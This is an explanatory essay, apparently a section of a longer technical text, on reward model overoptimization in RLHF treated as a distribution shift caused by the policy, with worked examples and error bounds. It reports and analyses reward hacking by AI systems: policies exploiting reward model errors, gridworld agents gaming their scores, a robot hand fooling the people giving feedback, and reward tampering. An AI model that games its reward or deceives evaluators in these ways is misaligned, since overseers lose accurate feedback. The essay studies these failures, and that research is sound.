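# Reward Model Overoptimization as Distribution Shift Caused by the Policy

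## What are reward models, overoptimization and distribution shift?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models to write responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices and expresses its predictions as scores. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well. Past some point the score keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. A common explanation is that training moves the language model's responses away from those the reward model learned from, so the scores become less accurate. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make this claim explicitly in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and treat overoptimization as a distribution shift problem.

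### How RLHF works

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given a prompt x and the response so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response y gives the probability of the whole response, π(y|x), so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In RLHF, the policy is the language model being trained.

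The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate answers that people have written. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this step for InstructGPT, the OpenAI models whose recipe later systems largely followed. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3, its general language model at the time, on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The fine-tuned model is the reference policy, from which later training starts and against which researchers measure drift. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that imitation has limits because people can often compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone or politeness seldom come down to a single correct response.

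In the second step, engineers sample two or more responses to the same prompt, usually from the reference policy, and a person picks the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgments on the answers of many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added a sentence cautioning that political offices change hands. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was both correct and many times longer, so we can't tell from the recorded choice alone whether correctness or length led to the preference.

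Such labels are noisy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on summarizing Reddit posts, used 64,832 comparisons collected under close supervision. The labelers agreed with the researchers on 77% of test comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

In the third step the comparisons become a score. Engineers typically take a copy of a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. They then assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend only on the difference between their scores:

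P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training looks for parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average over the dataset of

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss on a pair is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred response one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores the preferred response one point lower.

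Adding ten points to every score changes none of these probabilities, so the score has no natural zero and researchers have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss is an average over the pairs in the dataset, so if a kind of response appears in one pair out of a thousand, a badly wrong score for it barely changes the loss, and training does little to correct it.

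The fourth step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of responses that score well. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Most implementations also subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so the reward model supplied all the information about which responses were good. The score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for human judgments, which nobody collects at this stage.

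The recipe works well enough to have become standard. Labelers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the cycle by collecting comparisons on the newest policy and fitting a new reward model to them. But most of their own comparisons came from supervised models, and only some came from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

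### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to exploit a reward model, and it doesn't change the policy's parameters. The reference policy draws n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Each answer therefore takes n times as much generation compute. Researchers find the method useful because a single number, n, sets the strength of the optimization, and because the search stays close to the reference policy. A response can be selected only if it is among the n draws, so the method can make any given response at most n times as likely as it was before.

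*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning both eventually overoptimize the reward model and make responses worse. To measure quality cheaply, the study used a large fixed reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of human judges.

### Measuring drift with KL divergence

To say how far a policy has moved, researchers use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

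KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much likelier each outcome is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a reference policy gives a short answer 90% of the time and a long one 10% of the time, and the trained policy gives each half the time. The long answer has become five times as likely and the short one a little over half as likely, so the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. If the trained policy always gave the long answer, the divergence would be log 10, or about 2.3 nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

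Swapping the two policies in the first case gives 0.37 instead of 0.51. A true distance would be the same in both directions, which is why Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats the everyday phrase "KL distance" as a colloquialism. RLHF normally puts the trained policy first, so the KL divergence is large when the trained policy often writes things that the reference policy rarely wrote. It is also easy to estimate by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them.

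For best-of-n sampling, the divergence from the reference policy can be calculated exactly. If u is the fraction of the reference policy's output that scores below a given response, then u is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single draw and has density n·u^(n−1) for the best of n draws. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives a divergence of log n − (n−1)/n, provided that no two responses tie. This is 1.8 nats for 16 draws, 5.9 for 1,000, and only about 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used.

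The KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, but not what has changed. A policy that switched from American to British spelling half the time could have the same divergence of 0.51 nats as one that began to pad its answers. Gao and colleagues similarly caution that some changes to a policy raise the KL divergence without affecting reward, while small, targeted changes can alter its behavior substantially and add little KL.

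### Covariate shift and "out of distribution"

Covariate shift is a change in the inputs a model receives while the correct output for each input stays the same. For example, a spam filter trained on one company's mail and installed at another receives different messages, but whether a given message is spam doesn't change. The filter's error rate can rise simply because the second company's mail includes many messages of a kind that was rare at the first.

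A reward model takes a prompt and a pair of responses as input, and the correct output is a person's preference between the responses. The model learns from pairs that the reference policy wrote, then has to score responses from a policy that reinforcement learning keeps changing. A person comparing two given responses should judge them the same way whichever policy wrote them, and Ackermann and colleagues build this assumption into their mathematics. Under this assumption, the shift is a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the correct output for each input does not. Prompts can also shift, though the explanation discussed here concerns the responses. In the InstructGPT data, the reward model's prompts came partly from labelers and partly from OpenAI's customers, while the reinforcement learning stage used only customers' prompts.

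People often describe the unfamiliar responses as "out of distribution", which can mean either that an input is impossible under the training distribution, with probability exactly zero, or that it is merely rare. With language models, it is nearly always the latter. They compute token probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total. Because an exponential is never zero, every token has some probability at every position, and so does every string. Data from the reference policy therefore cover, in principle, everything that a later policy can write, and Ackermann and colleagues rely on this.

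If the reference policy writes a kind of response rarely enough, the reward model's training data will probably contain no examples of it, just as if the policy could never write it. The summarization dataset of Stiennon and colleagues contains about 130,000 responses, counting two per comparison, so a kind of response that the policy writes once in a million tries would appear 0.13 times on average. The difference between rare and impossible responses still matters for remedies. More samples from the same policy would eventually include a rare response but never an impossible one, and the KL divergence stays finite in the first case but becomes infinite in the second. Some responses do have a probability of exactly zero when engineers restrict sampling, for instance by always taking the most probable token, as Stiennon and colleagues did when generating summaries for their final evaluations.

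Rarity has to refer to kinds of response, because any particular long answer is extremely improbable. Even an ordinary 200-token answer has a probability of about 1 in 10^60 if each token has a probability of one half. The reward model was trained on too few examples of certain lengths, formats, languages or styles. The theory text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) traces the danger to styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the comparison data.

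### What overoptimization looks like

Overoptimization is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the term only for the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a strictly lower true reward. Ackermann and colleagues also include the stage at which quality stagnates while the proxy reward keeps rising. This wider definition is more useful, because the extra reward at that stage already brings no improvement in quality. Stiennon and colleagues used human judges to measure how optimizing against a reward model affected summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions were anticorrelated with human preferences.

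The most familiar example is length. Gao and colleagues imagine comparison data in which longer answers are always better, perhaps because they contain more of what the user needed. A reward model trained on this data gives longer answers higher scores, and nothing in the data shows where the benefit ends. Reinforcement learning then makes the answers longer, first with useful detail and later with padding, and the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues also report that in other experiments their optimized policies produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, and Ouyang and colleagues list "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults. Neither observation establishes that distribution shift was the cause, since a reward model can also overrate length in ordinary responses.

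Extreme overoptimization produces cruder failures. Lambert's examples include repeated text, sudden switches of language, excessive special characters, and mathematical reasoning that reads smoothly but reaches extremely wrong answers.

### A shift that the reward model helps to cause

In RLHF, the reward model's own scores determine which responses become more common, and those responses are its next inputs. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) uses the term policy-induced distribution shift. In most textbook cases of covariate shift, the cause lies outside the model, as when a hospital's patients grow older or a company enters a new market. The distribution in RLHF also keeps changing, because the policy moves further from the reference the longer and harder engineers optimize.

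Optimizing against a reward model shifts the distribution toward responses that the model overrates and away from those it underrates. Suppose the reference policy writes a certain kind of bad response once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it above everything else. The error is almost invisible on fresh pairs from the reference policy, since only about two pairs in a thousand contain such a response. But users would receive it 1% of the time under best-of-10 sampling, nearly 10% under best-of-100, and about 63% under best-of-1,000. Only the frequencies change, while the reward model and the human verdict on each response stay the same. If the reward model instead scores a rare and excellent kind of response below everything else, stronger optimization makes that response disappear, and its score soon stops mattering. By contrast, a change in a hospital's patients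 would expose both kinds of error in a classifier, more or less at random.

In RLHF, the policy causes the shift, so engineers have both distributions as language models. For any response, they can compute exactly how much more likely the trained policy is to write it than the reference policy was. A hospital, by contrast, can only guess at the distribution of its future patients.

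## Why did safety researchers in 2016 treat distributional shift and reward hacking as separate problems?

In 2016 the two problems seemed to arise at different stages of building a system. Reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward without doing what its designer wanted, seemed to result from a badly chosen objective. Distributional shift, in which a system meets inputs unlike its training data, seemed to result from incomplete learning. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out this division, and several later agendas kept some version of it. The paper's definition of reward hacking refers to an objective function that the designer writes down, and a written formula has no training data for new inputs to differ from.

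### Five problems, sorted by where the process went wrong

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the resulting system did something harmful and unexpected. They then ask at what stage the mistake occurred.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) sorts its five problems by the source of the error. In the first group, the designer has chosen the wrong objective, so that maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". This group contains reward hacking and negative side effects, such as a robot knocking over a vase because its reward covers only the task. The second group contains scalable oversight, in which the designer may know the right objective but can evaluate it only occasionally, so the system extrapolates badly from a few evaluations. In the third group, the objective is correct, and the system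 would behave well if its beliefs were perfect, but it has too little data, badly chosen data or a model that isn't expressive enough. This group contains safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift.

A fictional office-cleaning robot illustrates both problems. In reward hacking, a robot rewarded for an environment free of messes might switch off its vision, cover messes with something it can't see through, or hide from people who would point out new ones. In distributional shift, the robot could do a lot of damage in an office by using harsh materials that worked well on factory floors, or it might try to wash a pet with soap because it had never seen one. Experience in offices with pets would fix that last mistake, but more practice would only make the reward-hacking robot better at avoiding the sight of messes.

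The existing literature also encouraged the separation. Statisticians and machine learning researchers had written a good deal about distributional shift but much less about wrong objectives. Amodei and colleagues therefore review existing methods for distributional shift and offer exploratory suggestions for reward hacking.

### Two sets of remedies

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes distributional shift as a model being trained on one distribution, p₀, and deployed on another, p\*, with many labeled examples from p₀ and few or none from p\*. The goal is for the model to perform well on p\* most of the time and to know when it is performing badly. Speech recognition systems trained on clean recordings fail on both counts, because they make many errors on noisy recordings and are often highly confident in the wrong transcriptions.

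One remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies the influence of each training example x by p\*(x)/p₀(x) so that the weighted data match the new distribution. It assumes covariate shift, which Amodei and colleagues call a very strong and untestable assumption. The variance of the weighted estimate is also very large, or even infinite, unless the two distributions are close. If a reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in a thousand tries and the trained policy writes it half the time, each training example of that kind counts 500 times and every other example counts about half. A dataset of 10,000 responses would contain about ten of the rare kind, and those ten would carry half of the total weight. A sample that happened to contain seven or thirteen would make the total weight on that kind 30% too low or too high.

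Another remedy, which doesn't use weights, is to choose a well-specified model family, meaning one in which some setting of the parameters gives the true function. That setting is best under both distributions, so only the limited amount of data causes error. A misspecified model can't represent the true function, so its best parameters depend on which inputs are common. Amodei and colleagues note that models are often misspecified in practice, and hope that very expressive ones, such as large neural networks, might reduce the problem. They also suggest training on several distributions at once, and having the system ask a person or act cautiously when it detects unfamiliar inputs.

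Their suggestions for preventing reward hacking read more like computer security measures. Engineers could isolate the agent from its reward signal, cap the reward, combine several rewards, or plant deliberate vulnerabilities as trip wires and stop any agent that exploits one. A more ambitious proposal makes the reward function an agent that searches for situations the system rates highly but a human rates poorly.

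One item on this list, "reward pretraining", is close to what RLHF later did. Engineers fit a fixed reward function by supervised learning before the agent starts to act, so that the agent can't influence it. The paper warns that the reward function then can't learn anything further, which "may create other vulnerabilities". Because the reward model in RLHF is fixed in this way, it ends up scoring responses that its training data never covered, so a defense against reward hacking causes distributional shift.

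### The overlap in the 2016 paper

The section on reward hacking already contained the link between the two problems. It lists abstract rewards among six sources of hacking. A sophisticated reward has to refer to concepts that a neural network may need to learn, and neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a network err. Amodei and colleagues add that a learned reward function over many dimensions may be open to hacking if it takes pathologically high values along even one of them. The matching remedy is adversarial training, in which the network also learns from adversarial examples. They rightly note that this covers only part of reward hacking, since a robot can hack its reward by closing its eyes, without any flaw in a neural network.

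The Goodhart's law example in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also comes close to treating reward hacking as distributional shift. A designer notices that a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to the bleach it uses, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot then pours bleach down the drain. The designer's belief was accurate for the robots they had watched, which had no reason to waste bleach. One can describe this as a failure of generalization in which the designer, rather than a network, did the learning.

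Learned rewards also appear under scalable oversight, where the paper proposes training a model to predict the reward from a few evaluated episodes and using its predictions for the rest, with some allowance for their lower confidence. This is effectively a reward model, and the paper's phrase for this category, "bad extrapolations from limited samples", fairly describes how a reward model fails. But the discussion is mostly about learning with fewer reward evaluations. The suggested experiments test whether an agent that sees its reward on a random 10% of episodes can learn nearly as quickly as one that always sees it. The paper doesn't spell out that an agent trained on the predictions will move toward behavior whose predicted reward is too high. Its examples of distributional shift have outside causes, such as a new building or a noisy recording.

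### How later agendas drew the line

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, divided the problems differently. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) names two obstacles: specifying the right kind of objective, and designing systems that avoid unintended behavior even when the objective doesn't quite match the designer's intentions. Both concern objectives, so this division doesn't match the one between reward hacking and distributional shift. The closest of the paper's eight research areas to distributional shift is inductive ambiguity identification, listed first in MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2016). It concerns how to train systems to detect ambiguous cases and notify people of them.

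*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) gave the division an explicit definition. The paper introduces nine small environments in which an agent moves around a grid. Each environment has a reward function that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. An environment poses a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ. Five of the environments pose specification problems and four pose robustness problems.

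AI Safety Gridworlds (2017) classes reward hacking as a specification problem and distributional shift as a robustness problem. In its boat race, the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. It can earn as much by stepping back and forth on one tile as by sailing round the track, but the performance function counts only net clockwise progress. In another environment, the agent earns points for tomatoes that look watered, and it can put a bucket over its head so that all of them look watered. Both learning algorithms tested, A2C and Rainbow, found these tricks. In the distributional shift environment, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge, and in the test the bridge has moved by one cell. The agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal and loses one for each step. The trained agents averaged −72.5 and −78.5 in the test, sometimes running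 straight at the lava.

By this definition, RLHF has a specification problem whenever the proxy reward differs from human judgment. The gold reward model of Gao and colleagues serves as the hidden performance measure, since the policy never receives its scores and the experimenters use them to measure how far the visible reward has gone wrong. This comparison shows that overoptimization has occurred but not why, so it doesn't distinguish a mistaken formula from a network with no training data on a kind of response. It also treats the policy as the only learner. The reward model learns too, and its target, human judgment, is correct. The policy's new responses change the reward model's inputs, as the moved bridge did for the agent, so for the reward model the same failure is a robustness problem.

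Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems probably deserve higher priority than robustness problems. An agent has an incentive to overcome robustness problems, because a more robust agent collects more reward, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward function. When the reward is learned, this argument applies to the policy but not to the reward model. If the reward model is inaccurate on unfamiliar responses, the policy may collect more reward as a result, and nothing in reinforcement learning corrects the reward model. The gridworlds couldn't have shown this, because the researchers left out reward learning as too hard to express in such environments. They did warn that reward gaming could persist if a learned reward were slightly wrong where feedback was scarce.

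*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models such as Qwen3 in the gridworlds, still uses this division, with separate tables for specification and robustness. In one set of robustness runs, the agent averaged 46 points at avoiding water on an island and −34 under distributional shift, though scores varied greatly between episodes.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a broader agenda, puts distribution shift under robustness and the gaming of proxies under alignment, but connects the two. John Schulman co-authored it, as well as the 2016 paper and the overoptimization study by Gao and colleagues. Hendrycks and colleagues write that systems encoding proxies "must become more robust to optimizers", meaning adversarially robust. If one network defines a utility function and another must maximize it, the second will have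 an incentive to find and exploit errors in the first, much as an attacker looks for adversarial examples. They recommend regularly testing learned reward functions for loopholes and using anomaly detectors to help decide when to stop an agent.

Hendrycks and colleagues connect reward hacking with adversarial attacks, whereas their section on distribution shift deals with rare and extreme events, such as a traffic officer holding a stop sign upside down. The difference matters in practice. A reward model could be right about 99% of unfamiliar responses and still be a poor objective, because training pushes the policy towards the remaining 1%. Researchers usually measure robustness to shift by averaging over unfamiliar inputs, which would hide this problem. But the comparison with an attacker can also exaggerate the danger, since an attacker may submit any input, while a policy can exploit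 only the errors it comes across in its own outputs. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two areas might be unified, because systems built for the worst case may also cope better with unusual events.

### When the objective is itself a trained network

Some of the DeepMind researchers had by then proposed learning objectives in general instead of writing them. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, separate learning what to achieve, which is the reward model's task, from learning how to achieve it, which is the agent's. They hope this will solve all specification problems together, and offer a simple existence proof. If any behavior would satisfy the user, there is a reward function whose best policy behaves that way, for example one that gives a reward every few steps if and only if everything so far has been acceptable. The remaining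 questions are whether the reward model can represent such a function, learn it from a practical amount of data, and generalize correctly. The 2016 classification places these under learning, but when the reward is learned, they determine whether the objective is right.

When a reward model extrapolates badly, its prediction error becomes an error in the agent's objective. Leike and colleagues point out that networks with the usual piecewise linear units generalize linearly far from their training data, so the estimated reward would go to plus or minus infinity for extreme inputs. Suppose a reward model has learned from ordinary offices that each extra liter of bleach goes with half a point more approval. If it extrapolates linearly, it awards 50 points for a hundred liters. That prediction is an extrapolation error, and the agent that receives the 50 points has the wrong objective.

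On distributional shift, they point out that machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs from the distribution they were trained on. A reward model, however, has to be accurate on states the agent has never visited, both to draw it toward good ones and to keep it away from bad ones. They consider the problem more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward model is intact, while repairing the reward model requires more human feedback. They know of no principled solution, but suggest detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person, or widening the training distribution.

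Even so, they list "feedback distribution" and "reward hacking" as separate challenges. Of the ten approaches that they match to challenges, only online feedback, which means collecting human judgments while the agent trains, is meant to address both. Of these two challenges, they match uncertainty estimates only to feedback distribution and adversarial training only to reward hacking. They had a reason to keep reward hacking separate, because it includes reward tampering, in which the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. For example, a player of Super Mario World can execute arbitrary code from inside the game, and in theory an agent could use this to give itself a higher score. Preventing this requires secure software, because a more accurate reward model would not help.

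By 2023, RLHF was the main method for adapting language models, and a large survey, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), treated the two problems together as "reward misgeneralization and hacking". It argues that reward models can generalize badly even from correctly labeled data, and that optimizing an imperfect reward model leads to hacking. It separately discusses policies that misbehave after deployment even though their rewards were perfectly correct, which is distributional shift in the sense of the lava world.

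They then describe two ways in which training a reward model and a policy together causes shift. If engineers fit the reward model first and optimize the policy afterwards, the reward model will usually give inaccurate scores to responses unlike its training data, and optimization steers the policy toward those responses. If engineers keep collecting feedback on the policy's own outputs, features that the reward model overrates become more common in the new data, and features it underrates disappear. Errors can then accumulate, and feedback can't easily correct them once the policy has stopped producing alternatives to compare.

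Casper and colleagues call these joint-training problems tractable but class misgeneralization and hacking as fundamental, meaning that a full solution would require a method other than RLHF. They admit that the distinction is not sharp. Still, their classification implies that they don't expect fixing the shift to eliminate all hacking. Part of their reason is that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback, even with infinite data.

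Amodei and colleagues' test, whether the harm would survive infinite data, is still useful because it separates failures that look identical from the policy's side. Suppose a network learns the cleaning robot's reward from people's comparisons of videos. None of the videos shows a rug over a mess, the network scores a covered mess as a clean floor, and the robot starts covering messes. Someone who thinks only of reward hacking might rewrite the objective or guard the reward signal, when a few hundred comparisons that include rugs would probably be enough. Someone who thinks only of distributional shift would collect those comparisons, which would work as long as people can tell what is under the rug. Casper and colleagues describe a case in which people couldn't tell what had happened. Researchers trained a robotic hand to grasp an object, using human feedback on two-dimensional images, and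 the hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object. The people giving feedback took this for grasping, so more of their feedback would have rewarded the same behavior.

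## How does optimizing a policy carry it away from the reward model's training data?

The distribution-shift explanation of overoptimization combines three claims, and each can be true or false without the others. The drift claim is that training the policy moves its outputs away from the responses in the reward model's training data. The error claim is that this makes the reward model's scores less accurate. The remedy claim is that engineers can prevent overoptimization by keeping the outputs near the data or by collecting new data near the outputs.

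Papers usually don't distinguish between them. Gao and colleagues expect errors on unfamiliar responses to be the main reason the gold score eventually falls, but this is their interpretation of their curves. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the same explanation, and Liu and colleagues use it to justify the KL penalty.

A policy can drift from the reward model's training data without making the reward model less accurate, for example by switching to British spelling. A reward model can also be wrong about ordinary responses, so its errors can matter even with little drift. A KL penalty limits every change to the policy, good or bad, so it could reduce overoptimization even if drift did not increase the reward model's errors. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning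 from Human Feedback*, object that constraints of this kind also suppress potentially valuable improvement.

### The policy that maximizes a penalized reward

For a single prompt, let π₀ be the reference policy, π the policy in training and r(y) the proxy reward of response y. The usual training objective is

maximize E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where E_π means the average over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the KL penalty. This problem has an exact solution if π can be any distribution over responses. Define

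π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, with Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only at π = π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective. Its probabilities are the reference probabilities multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one.

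Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula to study how optimization changes a model's behavior (their β is the inverse of the one here). They note that PPO approximates it when training runs close to convergence and the policy is expressive enough. Engineers often stop earlier, so the formula describes the policy that training would approach if it continued.

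The ratio of any two probabilities under the optimum is

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

A response that was a thousand times less likely than another becomes equally likely once its score is higher by β log 1000, or about 6.9β. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.69 is enough. A response with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, whatever its score.

### A rare response with an inflated score

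Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a good one with a true value of 0.9, a mediocre one with a true value of 0.6, and a harmful one with a true value of 0.1. The reference policy writes each of the first two with probability 0.4995 and the harmful one with probability 0.001. The proxy reward equals the true value for the first two responses but is 2.0 for the harmful one.

This reward model looks very accurate on the reference policy's own output. Its average error is 0.0019, and it correctly ranks 99.6% of sampled pairs of different responses. The table shows how the optimal policy changes as the penalty weakens.

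| β | Good | Mediocre | Harmful | Mean proxy | Mean true value | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.350 | 0.012 | 0.808 | 0.786 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.683 | 0.206 | 0.111 | 0.961 | 0.749 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.0004 | 0.991 | 1.990 | 0.107 | 6.8 |

At first the policy mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and the true value rises. It peaks at about 0.789 near β = 0.39, when the harmful response has a probability of about 2%. By β = 0.25 the harmful response has cancelled the whole gain. It becomes as common as the good answer near β = 0.18, and at β = 0.1 the policy produces almost nothing else. Exponential reweighting could amplify the harmful response because the reference policy gave it a small but nonzero probability.

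The mean proxy reward rises throughout, as it would with any reward model. With t = 1/β, it grows with t at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy under the current optimum, which can't be negative. The mean true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance of true value and proxy under the same policy. True quality therefore improves while the two are positively correlated among the responses the policy now writes, and declines once the correlation turns negative. In the example, the correlation is 0.92 under the reference policy and −0.70 at β = 0.25.

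*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this change. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In one of the paper's simulations, a few autonomous cars regulate traffic among human drivers, and the designer rewards average speed to shorten commutes. Higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers, but the correlation breaks down once reinforcement learning optimizes for speed. The same happened in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in RLHF. Since the definition covers written formulas as well as learned rewards, the pattern doesn't depend on a neural network extrapolating badly. Hacking in this sense also starts later than overoptimization. In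 the earlier example, overoptimization begins when the true value passes its peak near β = 0.39, but hacking begins only near β = 0.25, where the policy becomes worse than the reference.

Testing the reward model on fresh comparisons from the reference policy would reveal overfitting, where the model has learned the peculiarities of its training sample, but it would miss the error behind overoptimization. Huang and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason. They call overoptimization a causal or counterfactual phenomenon, because the data don't cover all the alternatives and the policy can't directly evaluate the effects of choosing them.

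### Two bounds on the average error

Let v(y) be the true value of a response and e(y) = r(y) − v(y) the proxy's error. Let w(y) = π(y)/π₀(y) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of y. The average of w under the reference policy is 1, so

E_π[e] − E_π₀[e] = E_π₀[(w − 1)e],

which is the covariance of w and e under the reference policy. The average error therefore rises only to the extent that training favors the responses the proxy overrates.

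The first bound uses the chi-squared divergence, which is the variance of w under the reference policy:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = E_π₀[(w − 1)²].

By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a covariance can't exceed the square root of the product of the two variances. Hence

|E_π[e] − E_π₀[e]| ≤ √(χ²(π ‖ π₀) × Var_π₀(e)).

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies the same step to the proxy reward itself. It shows that if the proxy has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the square of the proxy's mean under a trained policy is at most the chi-squared divergence.

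The second bound uses the KL divergence and needs an assumption about the tails of the error. With μ as the mean error under the reference policy, assume that

E_π₀[exp(λ(e − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ.

Statisticians call such an error sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, and its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. We can reuse the solution of the penalized problem. With β = 1 and any function f as the reward, the objective can't exceed log Z, so

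E_π[f] − KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ log E_π₀[exp(f)].

Setting f = λ(e − μ) for a positive λ, and applying the assumption on the right, gives

λ(E_π[e] − μ) ≤ KL(π ‖ π₀) + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing λ = √(2KL)/σ, which makes the right side as small as possible, leaves

E_π[e] − μ ≤ σ√(2 KL(π ‖ π₀)).

The same argument with −e in place of e limits how far the average error can fall.

In the three-response example, we can compare both bounds with the actual rise in average error.

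| β | Actual rise in error | χ² | Chi-squared bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.19 | 0.026 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.210 | 12.4 | 0.212 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 1.88 | 982 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

The chi-squared bound is close in every row, while the KL bound is very loose under light optimization. The error has a standard deviation of only 0.06 under the reference policy, but the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian assumption is about 0.51 because it must allow for a rare error of 1.9. If the error has heavier tails than any normal distribution, no σ is large enough and the KL bound doesn't apply, which matters for whether KL penalties work.

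These bounds support the remedy claim mathematically. The gain in true value equals the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average error. At β = 0.5 the mean proxy rises by 0.056 and the error can rise by at most 0.026, so the true value must rise by at least 0.030 (it rises by 0.036). At β = 0.25 the proxy gain and the bound are both about 0.21, so the bound doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the gain in true reward from optimizing the proxy minus a penalty for leaving the base policy. The penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

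A small divergence guarantees that the average error stays near its starting value, but the error can also stay small when the divergence is large. Applying the guarantee requires knowing the error's variance or σ under the reference policy, which is hard to measure when human judgment defines the correct reward and the worst errors are rare.

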